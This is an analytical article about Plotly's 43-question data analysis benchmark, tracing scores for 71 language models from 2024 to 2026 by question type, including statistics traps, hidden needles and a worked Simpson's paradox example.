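# Plotly's data analysis exam and the four AI models that pass all 43 questions

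## Plotly's data analysis exam and how a model takes it

The software company Plotly gives new AI models an exam of 43 data analysis questions, and four models now pass every question. Plotly has tested 71 models, and none released before July 2026 earned an A, the grade for 39 or more passes, according to its *Two Years of LLM Progress on Data Analysis* (November 13, 2026).

The four models are OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. All are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and produce text one token at a time. A token is a unit of text, often part of a word, and companies charge for their models by the token. Plotly calls its exam DataAnalyticsBench, or sometimes PlotlyDataAnalyticsBench. It has tested new models on the exam since September 2026, and for the November study it added 22 older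 ones, the earliest from September 2024.

### Why a chart company tests models

Four founders started Plotly in 2012 in Montreal, where it still has its headquarters. The company gives away its best-known software: the charting libraries Plotly.js and Plotly.py, and Dash, a framework for building web applications around data. Plotly says people have downloaded these tools more than a billion times. It sells Dash Enterprise, a platform on which organizations run and share such applications, and Plotly Studio, which uses a language model to analyze a customer's data.

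When Plotly announced Studio in June 2025, the program turned a dataset into an application full of charts without any prompt from the user. Since May 2026 it has worked as an agent, meaning a model that looks at the result of each step before choosing the next. The user asks a question in ordinary language, and the model plans the analysis, writes and runs code, inspects the resulting charts and continues, stopping to ask for guidance if the request is ambiguous (Brown, 2026, *Plotly Studio*). The exam tests much the same kind of work.

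Plotly says it tests models because its products and libraries work with any of them and customers look to it for recommendations. Any model can write code that uses the free libraries, but Studio is more restricted. According to Plotly's product specifications, cloud users get Anthropic's models through Plotly, and only Enterprise customers can connect a model of their choice, so Plotly chooses for everyone else. In an undated entry on its public roadmap, Plotly was considering how to supply models to customers who have no provider of their own, and wanted the best quality it could offer at a reasonable price. An exam that records each model's score and cost would help with that decision.

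Plotly does not have its own flagship model among those tested, so it lacks the most obvious motive to bias the results. But it does have a product whose appeal depends on customers believing that models have become good at data analysis, and the headline finding supports that belief. This is a reason to want details of how Plotly arrived at the scores, though it is not evidence that they are wrong.

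### One question, from start to finish

A language model on its own takes in text and puts out text. To have it analyze data, a tester needs a harness, the software that gives the model the question, the data and its tools, and collects its answer. In agents of this kind, the harness generally makes a first call to the model with the instructions, a description of the tools, the question and some view of the data. The model replies with code, perhaps to list the columns of a table and count the missing values. The harness runs the code, adds the output to the conversation and sends the full conversation back in a second call. This continues until the model replies with an answer instead of more code. On Plotly's exam, the answer then either passes or fails.

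Plotly has published figures on the size of this exchange for one model, Particle-1, which the San Francisco startup Particle AI released on October 28, 2026. Plotly's *Particle-1 Benchmark Results for Data Analysis* reports averages of about 10 model calls, 380,000 tokens read and 6,900 tokens written per question. That is roughly 38,000 tokens read and 690 written per call. One run, a single pass through all 43 questions, takes about 430 calls and reads more than 16 million tokens. The median question took 16 seconds.

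The ratio is lopsided because the model works in a loop and keeps no memory between calls, so each call has to include the whole conversation so far, including the same opening instructions. Providers therefore store their processing of text they have already received (a cache) and charge much less when that text is sent again. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, points out that an agent may reread far more cached text than it reads fresh text. Particle-1 did so on this exam, with 80% of what it read coming from the cache, which leaves about 76,000 fresh tokens per question. Other models take the exam differently. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from which Particle AI made Particle-1, needed 7 calls per question and read about 280,000 tokens.

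A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine what it does. V4.1 Flash has open weights, meaning that its developer, the Chinese company DeepSeek, publishes them. The license permits commercial use, so anyone with enough hardware can download, run and alter the model. Particle AI trained it further through a small add-on covering about 1.25% of the parameters and has kept the result closed.

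Plotly reached the 22 older models through OpenRouter, a service that lets software call models from many companies in one common way, so a tester does not need a separate account and separate code for OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and the rest. *Datalore 2026.1 Help*, the documentation for JetBrains' analysis software, also names OpenRouter as one way for customers to connect their own provider. In the November study, a model's release date is the day it became available on OpenRouter, and the older models' costs are OpenRouter's prices in November 2026, which may differ from what the models cost when they were new.

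Every model used the same harness and was graded the same way. This makes the scores comparable, but a total out of 43 doesn't separate skill with tools from skill at analysis. A model from 2024 that handles tools clumsily will fail questions for that reason as well as for weak analysis.

### The 43 questions and the grades

Plotly sorts its questions into six kinds.

| Kind | Questions | What the model faces |
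|---|---|---|
| Analytics questions | 20 | A regular analysis task |
| Ambiguous questions | 5 | A request open to more than one reading |
| Impossible requests | 5 | A question the data cannot answer, where the right response is to say so |
| Data quality | 3 | Possible faults in the data itself, as in the audit of a table before a board report |
| Statistics traps | 5 | A question whose obvious calculation leads to a wrong conclusion |
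| Hidden needles | 5 | An open-ended request, with a pattern planted in the data for the model to find |

The letter grade depends on the share of questions passed. An A requires at least 90%, or 39 of the 43 questions. A B is 35 to 38, a C is 31 to 34, a D is 26 to 30, and anything lower is an F. Each question is worth 2.3 percentage points, so a single one can change a model's grade.

Each question counts the same, so the 20 analytics questions carry nearly half the weight. A model that passed only those 20 would still get an F. One that passed everything except the statistics traps and the hidden needles would score 33, a C. An A allows at most four misses, so a model must pass at least six of those ten questions to get one. The ten questions test judgment, specifically whether a model checks a calculation that looks fine and whether it finds something it wasn't told to look for.

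### What Plotly has not disclosed

Plotly reports the scores without saying who or what grades the answers. A short program could check the answer to a question with one correct number, but much of the exam can hardly be graded that way. For example, Particle-1 failed one question because it found the relevant signal about some underperforming wind farms but dismissed it as a reporting artifact. A person or another language model has to read such an answer and judge its reasoning. Both kinds of grader make mistakes, and readers cannot tell how many without a description of the grading rules or a rate of agreement between graders.

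Plotly writes that it hid patterns in the data, so it must have made or altered at least some of the datasets. The subjects it mentions include alarm logs, component failures and wind farms. It presents the exam as a test of real-world data analysis but does not explain whether the underlying records come from real businesses. Planting a pattern lets the examiner know the answer in advance, but a model can report true and interesting oddities and still fail because they were not the one Plotly had in mind. This happened to Particle-1 on the alarm logs.

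Plotly also doesn't say whether the harness is Studio's own agent or a simpler program built for testing. This matters to a customer because a model may do better or worse inside Studio than in another program with different instructions and tools.

Plotly publishes scores, costs, times and short paraphrases of some questions, but not the full questions, the datasets, the harness's code or transcripts of the models' work. Keeping exam questions private is reasonable, because questions that circulate can end up in the training data of later models, which may then recall answers instead of working them out. The protection is incomplete, since every run sends the questions to the companies that serve the models. Plotly has much less reason to withhold the grading rules, since it could describe its grader in a paragraph without revealing any questions or answers.

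### The older benchmark for working apps

Plotly also runs an older benchmark that is easy to confuse with the exam, since both concern AI and data and both have produced scores at or near 100%. *Chasing Nines on AI Reliability Benchmarks* (Najam, 2025) described it in November 2025, when Studio still worked by turning a dataset into an application. Each weekday morning, Plotly's system had Studio generate an application from each of more than 100 datasets. A browser-testing tool then opened every application, searched the page for error messages and took a screenshot. Plotly was checking for crashes, data formats that the application could not handle and components that failed to load.

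Early versions of Studio succeeded about 30% of the time. By November 2025, Studio produced a working application from every dataset within three attempts, which Plotly reported as 100%. Allowing three attempts raises the success rate considerably. If each attempt independently succeeded 80% of the time, 99.2% of datasets would still yield a working application. Najam acknowledges such inconsistency and shows a stock-price dataset that passed, failed and passed again, which the system labeled "flaky".

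The benchmark has since grown to 302 datasets with three attempts at each, and Plotly reports a success rate of 99.1%. This figure probably counts attempts, because 898 successes in 906 attempts rounds to 99.1%, while no whole number of datasets out of 302 does. That would make it a stricter measure than the old 100%, but some individual results complicate this reading because they show only one attempt. For the iris flower dataset, Plotly (2025) lists a single attempt, from December 20, and Plotly's *Comprehensive Dataset* (2026) lists a single attempt from February 6.

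The older benchmark is much more open than the exam. Visitors to its page can browse the generated dashboards, download the data and examine the code. They can check whether Studio builds applications that run, and Najam claims no more than that, writing that Plotly was "not doing AI evals in the traditional sense, yet". The older benchmark tests Plotly's own product, while the exam, which followed within a year, compares models.

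Anscombe's quartet, one of the 302 datasets, illustrates the difference between the two. It is a classic teaching example made up of four small sets of numbers with almost identical averages, spreads and correlations. On a chart, one set is a loose line, one is a smooth curve, one is a nearly perfect line with a single stray point, and one is a vertical stack with a single distant point that creates the whole apparent trend. A dashboard that showed only the summary statistics, and so presented the four sets as much the same, would load without an error message and pass the checks that Najam describes, but the same conclusion would be a wrong answer to an exam question about those numbers.

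## Results for 71 models released from September 2024 to November 2026

The 71 models are the 49 current models on Plotly's leaderboard and 22 older ones, which show how quickly earlier models improved. The older models range from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, released in September 2024, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026. The leaderboard had 36 models on October 31 and 49 on November 13, when Plotly updated the study.

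Of the 71 models, 34 were released in fall 2026, which Plotly counts from September. The other 37 were released over the previous two years, only four of them in the first six months.

| Older model | Developer | Released | Weights | Score out of 43 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Alibaba | Sep 2024 | Open | 10 | F |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | Nov 2024 | Closed | 20 | F |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | Dec 2024 | Open | 6 | F |
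| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | Dec 2024 | Open | 17 | F |
| DeepSeek V3 0324 | DeepSeek | Mar 2025 | Open | 21 | F |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | Apr 2025 | Open | 4 | F |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | Apr 2025 | Closed | 27 | D |
| o3 | OpenAI | Apr 2025 | Closed | 32 | C |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | Jun 2025 | Closed | 30 | D |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | Jul 2025 | Open | 30 | D |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | Aug 2025 | Closed | 28 | D |
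| GPT-5 | OpenAI | Aug 2025 | Closed | 35 | B |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | Sep 2025 | Closed | 30 | D |
| GLM 4.6 | Z.ai | Sep 2025 | Open | 31 | C |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | Nov 2025 | Closed | 27 | D |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | Dec 2025 | Closed | 37 | B |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Google | Dec 2025 | Closed | 24 | F |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | Jan 2026 | Open | 32 | C |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | Feb 2026 | Closed | 35 | B |
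| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | Mar 2026 | Closed | 34 | C |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | Apr 2026 | Closed | 33 | C |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Jul 2026 | Closed | 39 | A |

### From GPT-4o to the first A

The four models from fall 2024 and the following winter all earned an F. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o did best, passing 20 of 43 questions, and DeepSeek V3 came second with 17.

OpenAI's o3, released in spring 2025, earned the first C by passing 32 questions. OpenAI had trained it to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick came out in the same month. GPT-4.1 passed 27 questions and Maverick passed 4, the lowest of the 22 scores. Maverick was five months newer than GPT-4o but passed a fifth as many questions, so a recent release date was a poor predictor of how well a model would do.

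GPT-5 earned the first B in August 2025, passing 35 of the 43 questions. No other model that Plotly lists for that summer passed more than 30. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 30, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 passed 28, and OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b passed 27.

After that the best scores fell. No model from fall 2025 earned a B, and the highest score that season was 31, by GLM 4.6 from the Chinese company Z.ai. GPT-5.1 passed 27 questions, eight fewer than GPT-5 and no more than GPT-4.1 had passed in April. GPT-5.2 passed 37 in December, two more than GPT-5, but GPT-5.4 passed only 34 in March 2026. Anthropic's scores also fell, from 35 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February to 33 for Claude Opus 4.7 in April.

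The drops of two and three questions are no larger than the differences Plotly has seen between repeat runs of a single model. The drop of eight is much larger, but GPT-5.1 may have done less work on each question, since it took a median of 11 seconds where GPT-5 took 82. The low scores for fall 2025 also depend on which models Plotly picked. The 22 do not include two of that season's flagships, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

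In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol became the first model to earn an A, with a score of 39, the minimum for that grade. Five other models from that summer earned a B.

The largest jump in the best score came in spring 2025, when o3 answered 11 more questions correctly than a DeepSeek model from the month before and 12 more than GPT-4o. The best score rose by only seven more over the next 15 months. These results only partly support Plotly's view that "models only started getting good at data analysis this summer", after almost two years in which the best model of each season gained a few questions at a time. GPT-5.2 was two questions short of an A in December 2025. If Plotly had set the bar for an A at 85% instead of 90%, the first A would have come seven months earlier, and the summer of 2026 would look much less like a turning point.

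The number of models with high scores rose abruptly after spring 2026. By the end of that spring, only GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had earned a B or better. Six more models did so in summer 2026, and another 30 did in the fall.

### Fall 2026 and the four perfect scores

By November 13, Plotly had tested 34 models from fall 2026. Of these, 20 earned an A, 10 earned a B, and four earned a C or lower. Of the 37 models from the previous two years, 28 earned a C or lower.

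GPT-6 Astra was the first model to pass all 43 questions. OpenAI began releasing it to a limited set of organizations on September 3, as the programmer Simon Willison noted that day in *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026). It came out about two months after the first model to earn an A, and in the same month that Plotly began testing new models. GPT-6.1 Sol, also released in September, was the second to pass every question. The best models have scored at or near the maximum for almost as long as Plotly has been using the exam.

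OpenAI says in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra that the model handles ambiguous instructions better than its predecessors, filling in routine gaps from context and asking a question when the answer could change the outcome. An analyst would value this improvement, but it could not have raised the model's score on this exam by much, because GPT-5 had already passed all five ambiguous questions.

The other two perfect scores came in November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed all 43 questions, ten more than Claude Opus 4.7 had passed in April. Gemini 4 Hydrogen did the same within days. Its result is perhaps more surprising, because Google launched it on November 12 as a fast, cost-efficient model for everyday tasks and agents (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen*). Plotly reported its score the next day. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, from the line of models that Google had previously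 sold on speed and price, passed 24 questions in December 2025.

These results also ended OpenAI's lead on the exam. OpenAI had the best model in six of the eight seasons before fall 2026, and open-weight models from China led the other two. On November 13, OpenAI shared first place with Anthropic and Google. The exam cannot rank the four models any further because they all pass every question.

Two newer flagship models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, are not on the list of perfect scores, and Plotly's study does not mention them. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues had tested both by November 26 on a benchmark of 206 professional tasks, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026). Either Plotly had not tested the two models by November 13 or each missed at least one question, and the first seems more likely.

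Between July and November, models from 12 labs earned an A. The only one before September was OpenAI's, so the other 11 labs earned their first A within about two and a half months. Plotly does not explain whom it counts as a lab, and the 12 may include companies that did not train a model from scratch. Particle-1, which passed 40 questions, is a fine-tune, or further-trained version, of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which passed 36. Ember-1, from the company Fireworks, passed 39 and is a fine-tune of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which passed 35. Each fine-tune passed four more questions than its original and earned an A instead of a B. Plotly cautions that Particle-1's gain is approximate because it is based on one run of each model.

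### Open-weight models and closed ones

All four models with perfect scores are closed, so customers can use them only through the developer or a company it has authorized. An organization that wants to keep its data on its own machines needs a model with open weights, and the best of those missed a few questions on this exam.

Plotly's release dates make it possible to work out how long open-weight models took to match the scores that closed models had reached.

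| Score | First closed model to reach it | First open-weight model to reach it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | GPT-4o, Nov 2024 | DeepSeek V3 0324, Mar 2025 | 4 months |
| 30 | o3, Apr 2025 | Kimi K2, Jul 2025 | 3 months |
| 32 | o3, Apr 2025 | Kimi K2.5, Jan 2026 | 9 months |
| 35 | GPT-5, Aug 2025 | A summer 2026 model | 10 to 12 months |
| 37 | GPT-5.2, Dec 2025 | A summer 2026 model | 6 to 8 months |
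| 39 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Jul 2026 | Inkling 2 Small, Nov 2026, or an earlier fall model | At most 4 months |
| 43 | GPT-6 Astra, Sep 2026 | None by Nov 13, 2026 | Over 2 months so far |

The delay before an open-weight model matches a closed model's score has no clear trend, and very small differences in score can change it a lot. Kimi K2 came within two questions of o3 after three months, but it took another six months for an open-weight model to match o3. Open-weight models in the table have matched every closed-model record below the maximum score that lasted more than a few weeks.

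In summer 2026 two open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash, passed 38 of the 43 questions, one fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol. Qwen 3.8 27B has 27 billion parameters and needs much less memory to run than its predecessor Qwen 2.5 72B, which has 72 billion and passed 10 questions.

Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, passed 39 questions in November. Plotly calls it the best open-weight model from outside China, which implies that at least one Chinese open-weight model did as well or better. The previous best score that Plotly lists for a non-Chinese open-weight model was 27, by gpt-oss-120b, from summer 2025. Despite its name, Inkling 2 Small has 594 billion parameters, of which it uses 17 billion for any one token, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026). It therefore does less computing per token than Qwen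 3.8 27B, which passed one question fewer, but running it requires storing 22 times as many parameters.

Thinking Machines Lab also launched it with closed weights on November 5 and planned to publish the weights the following week, after outside testers had checked the model's safety.

Open-weight models trail by much more on broader tests. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis combines results from many tests into an Intelligence Index. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65, the highest of 74 models, according to the firm's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Inkling 2 Small scores 31, according to its *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026). Qwen 3.8 27B scores 20, the same as Inkling 2 Mini, a smaller Inkling model described in the firm's *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026).

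| Model | Weights | Plotly's exam, out of 43 | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | 43 | 65 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Open | 39 | 31 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | Open | 38 | 20 |

Claude Fable 5.2 scores more than three times as high as Qwen 3.8 27B on the Index, but it answered only five more exam questions correctly. Small models may now be able to do most of the work the exam covers, in which case a company with similar questions has little reason to pay for the largest model. The exam may also have too few hard questions to show the difference between the two models. Claude Fable 5.2 answered every question correctly, so its score does not show the upper limit of its ability. Both explanations could be true, and the totals are not enough to determine how much each contributes.

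## The six kinds of question and where models improved

Models improved much faster on some of the exam's six kinds of question than on others, which the total scores don't show. Plotly has broken down the scores by kind for five OpenAI models, from GPT-4o, which earned an F, to GPT-6.1 Sol, which passed all 43 questions.

| Kind (number of questions) | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol |
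|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytics questions (20) | 13 | 19 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Ambiguous questions (5) | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Impossible requests (5) | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Data quality (3) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Statistics traps (5) | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Hidden needles (5) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| All (43) | 20 | 35 | 37 | 39 | 43 |

GPT-5 passed 15 more questions than GPT-4o, ten of them in the first three rows. GPT-6.1 Sol passed eight more than GPT-5, only one of them in those rows. OpenAI's models became competent at ordinary requests first, and later at questions where the ordinary approach goes wrong.

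### Analytics questions

An analytics question has a definite answer. The model has to pick the right columns, filter and combine them correctly, and report the result. An invented example is "Which region had the highest sales last quarter?"

A model can get even a question this simple wrong. Suppose one table lists orders with their total prices and another lists the items in each order. If the model joins the two tables and then adds up the order totals, a $100 order with three items counts as $300. The code runs without an error message, but regions where customers buy many items at once appear to have higher sales than they do.

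GPT-4o failed seven of the 20 analytics questions, though some of those failures may reflect poor tool use. GPT-5 failed one, and the three later models in the table failed none.

### Ambiguous questions

A request is ambiguous when two sensible readings of it give different answers. AI Council's *Welcome to Our Data Benchmark*, the summary of a talk on testing models, gives the example of "revenue", which can mean bookings or collections. If a customer signs a $120,000 contract in March and pays the first $10,000 that month, March revenue is $120,000 if it means bookings and $10,000 if it means collections. dbt Labs, which makes data preparation software, gives the example of "account", which marketing, sales and engineering may each define differently. A model typically fails by choosing one reading without mentioning that there are others.

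What the model should do instead is less obvious. Chris Parmer, a co-founder of Plotly, writes in *A First Look at Fable* that when an ambiguity is consequential, an agent should pause and ask the user. His view may be close to the one behind the exam. The condition is important because an agent that asked about every vague word would be tiresome to use. The contract above clearly meets the condition, since one answer is 12 times the other. If someone asks about "recent" orders and every reasonable cutoff gives the same result, the agent should just answer.

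Gomm, Wolff and Hulsebos (2025), in *Are We Asking the Right Questions?*, expect more of the system. They treat ambiguity as a normal feature of cooperation, in which the user and the system share responsibility for specifying the query. They argue that a system can resolve many ambiguous queries by reasoning. On this view, a model could pass by choosing the more likely reading and stating its choice.

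Plotly has not explained whether a model can pass its exam by asking the user a question, by stating an assumption, or by either. Plotly's *Agentic Analytics* says that Studio asks questions in such cases, so asking can presumably earn a pass.

GPT-4o passed two of the five ambiguous questions, and every later model in the table passed all five. This seems to conflict with the complaint in AI Council's talk summary that Anthropic's Opus models, though clearly more intelligent than its Sonnet models, still accept the first answer and don't ask for clarification. Newer models may have improved. Parmer tried Claude Fable 5 on five analyses in Studio the day Anthropic released it and found that it asked good questions, but this was an informal trial by someone with a product to sell. Another possible explanation is that the exam's five questions are easier to recognize as ambiguous than a colleague's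 offhand request for "revenue".

### Impossible requests

When a request is impossible, the model has to state that the data cannot answer it and, ideally, what data would. An invented example is a request for each product's profit margin when the table lists prices but no costs. A model fails if it assumes that costs are, say, 60% of the price and presents the result as a finding.

A question can be unanswerable even when no column is missing. Hex, which also sells data analysis software and built a benchmark called DataBench, describes a model that confidently judged a marketing campaign not worth the money, although the data needed to decide this did not exist. Such mistakes are easy to make because there is usually something to calculate. If sales rose from 1,000 to 1,100 units during a campaign, a model can report a 10% increase and divide it by the cost. But without a comparison group,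 nobody can tell how many of the extra 100 units the company would have sold anyway. dbt Labs includes "Can it say no?" in its list of questions that a benchmark for data agents should answer.

GPT-4o already passed four of the five impossible requests, its best result on any kind of question. A model with tools can list the columns of a table and see that costs are missing, which is much easier than judging from memory whether it knows something. A model that turned down every request would also pass all five, so a high score here means little unless the model also does well on the analytics questions. GPT-4o passed 13 of those 20, so it wasn't refusing everything, but it may have given up too easily on some of the other seven.

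### Data quality

A data quality question tests whether the model detects faults in the records. In a common example from the AI Council talk summary, the payment processor Stripe records amounts in cents, while a company's platform may store dollars. A $49 order then appears as 49 in one table and 4,900 in the other, and a few unconverted rows can make up most of a total.

Models can fail these questions by missing a real fault or by reporting one where the data is fine. Somebody has to investigate each false warning, and if the model recommends throwing out good rows, the final figures may be worse than if nobody had checked. This second error is easy to underrate because a long list of warnings looks diligent.

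GPT-4o and GPT-5 each passed one of the three data quality questions, GPT-5.2 passed two, and GPT-5.6 Sol passed all three. This is the only kind of question on which GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o. With only three questions, one lucky or unlucky answer changes a model's score by 33 percentage points.

### A statistics trap, worked through

In a statistics trap, the obvious calculation is arithmetically correct but gives the wrong answer to the question. To illustrate a classic type, suppose a manager has records of 2,000 customer support tickets and asks which of two teams resolves them better.

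| Team | Easy tickets resolved | Hard tickets resolved | All tickets resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81 of 90 (90%) | 273 of 910 (30%) | 354 of 1,000 (35.4%) |
| B | 765 of 900 (85%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 785 of 1,000 (78.5%) |

Team A resolves a higher share of both easy and hard tickets than team B. But the obvious calculation, one line of code that divides the tickets each team resolved by the tickets it received, puts team B ahead by 43 percentage points.

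Both comparisons are correct. A team's overall rate is the average of its rates on easy and hard tickets, weighted by how many of each it received. Only 9% of team A's tickets were easy, while 90% of team B's were:

- Team A: 0.09 × 90% + 0.91 × 30% = 35.4%
- Team B: 0.90 × 85% + 0.10 × 20% = 78.5%

The overall rates mostly reflect which team got the hard tickets. If team A had received team B's mix of tickets and kept its own success rates, it would have resolved 84% of them, compared with team B's 78.5%. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

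An analyst should report the rates for easy and hard tickets separately and point out how different the two workloads are. If the manager insists on one number per team, the analyst can apply each team's rates to the same mix of tickets. The two teams together received 990 easy tickets and 1,010 hard ones, and on that mix team A's rates give 59.7% and team B's give 52.2%.

A careful analyst would add that team A's lead on easy tickets could be chance. The lead is 5 points, but team A handled only 90 easy tickets and the margin of error is about 7 points. The evidence is stronger on hard tickets, where the lead is 10 points and the margin of error is about 8.

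It also matters who decides that a ticket is hard. Splitting the results by difficulty makes the comparison fairer if a dispatcher labels every ticket on arrival. But if the teams themselves label a ticket hard after failing to resolve it, the label partly measures their own performance, and the split could hide a real advantage for team B. The table doesn't show how the company assigns the labels, so the best answer to the manager may include asking.

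Traps like this one are hard for an agent to catch because the code runs without an error. When a model's code crashes, the harness sends back the error message and the model can try again. The one-line ticket calculation runs the first time and returns two percentages, so the model has to check the result without being prompted.

Plotly's account of Particle-1, which passed all five traps, gives some idea of what helps. Particle-1 broke aggregate numbers down before drawing conclusions from them, as the ticket question requires. It also stated its rule whenever it called something unusual, which suggests that at least one trap concerns outliers. A common rule flags any value more than two standard deviations from the average, where the standard deviation measures how spread out the values are. If the sales of 1,000 stores follow a normal bell curve, this rule will flag about 46 of them even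 when nothing is wrong at any store. A reader who knows the rule can allow for this.

GPT-4o failed all five traps. GPT-5 passed three, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol each passed four, and GPT-6.1 Sol passed all five. As of October 31, only nine of the 36 models on Plotly's leaderboard had passed all five.

### Hidden needles

A hidden needle question starts with an open request that doesn't suggest a particular calculation. Plotly has paraphrased two of the five. One is to find anything anomalous in a set of alarm logs, and the other is to explain why some wind farms underperform.

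This is hard because even a small table has many combinations of columns. In a maintenance table with 12 columns, for example, parts from one supplier might fail in one type of machine during cold weather. The pattern may be visible only in those three columns together, and there are 220 ways to choose three columns from 12. A model can write a loop that checks all 220, but if its test has a false alarm rate of 5%, about 11 combinations will look interesting by chance alone, and the model still has to judge which result matters. A model that checks only the two or three most obvious combinations will probably avoid false alarms but miss the pattern.

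Parmer saw some of this difficulty in his trial of Claude Fable 5. By default the model worked for up to about ten steps, or 15 minutes, and he struggled to get it to explore freely and raise new questions as it went. He suspects that developers train models this way to keep agents from straying too far. Still, in Parmer's Apple Health data, the model found a relationship between hiking and VO2 max, a measure of fitness, that Plotly had earlier found only by steering the analysis more closely.

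A model may describe the expected pattern instead of the one a plot shows. In *LLMs are getting much better at interpreting counterintuitive plots*, Couch and Altman (2026) had models make and interpret plots that showed surprising trends. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often failed to describe these plots accurately, and in one condition all three scored in single digits. Models released in the months before June 2026 did much better.

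Extra analysis can make this problem worse. Posit (2026), the data science software company that published Couch and Altman's results on its blog, reports in a July newsletter that adding a modeled result substantially lowers the chance that an AI model will notice an oddity in the plot. Perhaps the AI model stops looking because the modeled result offers a ready-made conclusion. An agent on Plotly's exam could easily cause the same problem by fitting a trend line before looking properly at the chart.

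The two improvements came at different times, though. Couch and Altman saw their jump by June 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July and found only two of Plotly's five needles, the same number as GPT-5 eleven months earlier. Describing a surprising chart accurately seems to be a different skill from deciding which chart to draw, and finding a needle requires both.

### Thirteen questions decide the top grades

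GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol passed every analytics question, ambiguous question and impossible request. These make up 30 of the 43 questions, so OpenAI's later models in the table differ only on the other 13. A model that passes only those 30 gets a D. If it also passes five of the other 13 it gets a B, and with nine it gets an A. GPT-5.2 passed seven of the 13, GPT-5.6 Sol passed nine, and GPT-6.1 Sol passed them all.

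GPT-6.1 Sol passed three needle questions and one trap question that GPT-5.6 Sol failed. The two models' results are otherwise the same. Five needles is a very small sample, but the gain is unlikely to be luck. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of two in five, GPT-6.1 Sol would have found all five needles in about one of every 100 runs. Three other models, two of them from other companies, have also found all five.

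Plotly claims that models only became good at data analysis in the summer of 2026. That date is about a year late for ordinary, ambiguous and impossible requests, since GPT-5 passed 29 of 30 in August 2025. It is slightly early for hidden needles, at least among the OpenAI models in the table, none of which found more than two until September 2026.

A small difference in total scores can therefore mask a large difference in one ability. Qwen 3.8 27B, the small open-weight model that passed 38 questions, finished five behind Claude Fable 5.2. Those five could be scattered mistakes, or they could be every hidden needle on the exam. Missing every hidden needle would barely matter to a company that wants answers to routine questions about sales, but it would make the model a poor choice for one that wants to search maintenance records for early signs of failure.

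### The three questions Particle-1 failed

Particle-1 is the best available example of how a strong model fails, because Plotly has described all three questions it got wrong. One was a data quality question and the other two were hidden needle questions.

The data quality question asked for an audit of a table before a board report. Particle-1 thoroughly checked for duplicates, missing values, date ranges and inconsistent units. But it treated one pattern as a contradiction, although other parts of the data explain it, and advised the user not to trust those rows. Plotly does not say what the pattern was. As an invented example, negative quantities in a sales table could look like errors, when another column shows that all of those rows are returns. Removing them on the model's advice would overstate sales to the board.

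The alarm log failure is the most debatable of the three, because Particle-1 did find several real oddities in the log. How much the failure matters depends on whether the planted pattern was the one an engineer would most need to know about or just one curiosity among several. Plotly has not described the pattern in enough detail for outsiders to tell.

The wind farm error is more clearly a mistake. Particle-1 found the relevant signal but dismissed it at the last step as a reporting artifact, a product of how people or instruments recorded the data. An analyst can usually check such a suspicion. If a farm's meter had failed to record some of its output, for instance, the payments for its electricity should show no matching drop.

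In both the audit error and the wind farm error, Particle-1 attributed a real feature of the data to bad records. Two cases aren't enough to establish a pattern, but treating the data with more suspicion would not have prevented either error. The model needed to use the rest of the data to check whether the records were bad before acting on that explanation.

### Particle-1 and its base model

Particle-1 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra each passed 40 questions, while Particle-1's base model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, passed 36. All three passed every analytics, ambiguous and impossible question, so their results differ only on the other 13.

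| Kind (number of questions) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Particle-1 | GPT-6.1 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data quality (3) | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Statistics traps (5) | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Hidden needles (5) | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Particle-1's net gain of four questions over its base model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, came from traps and needles, two from each. Both models passed two of the three data quality questions, but Particle-1 failed the board report audit, which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed, so Particle-1 must have passed a data quality question that its base model failed. At least six questions changed outcome between the two models, five in Particle-1's favor and one against.

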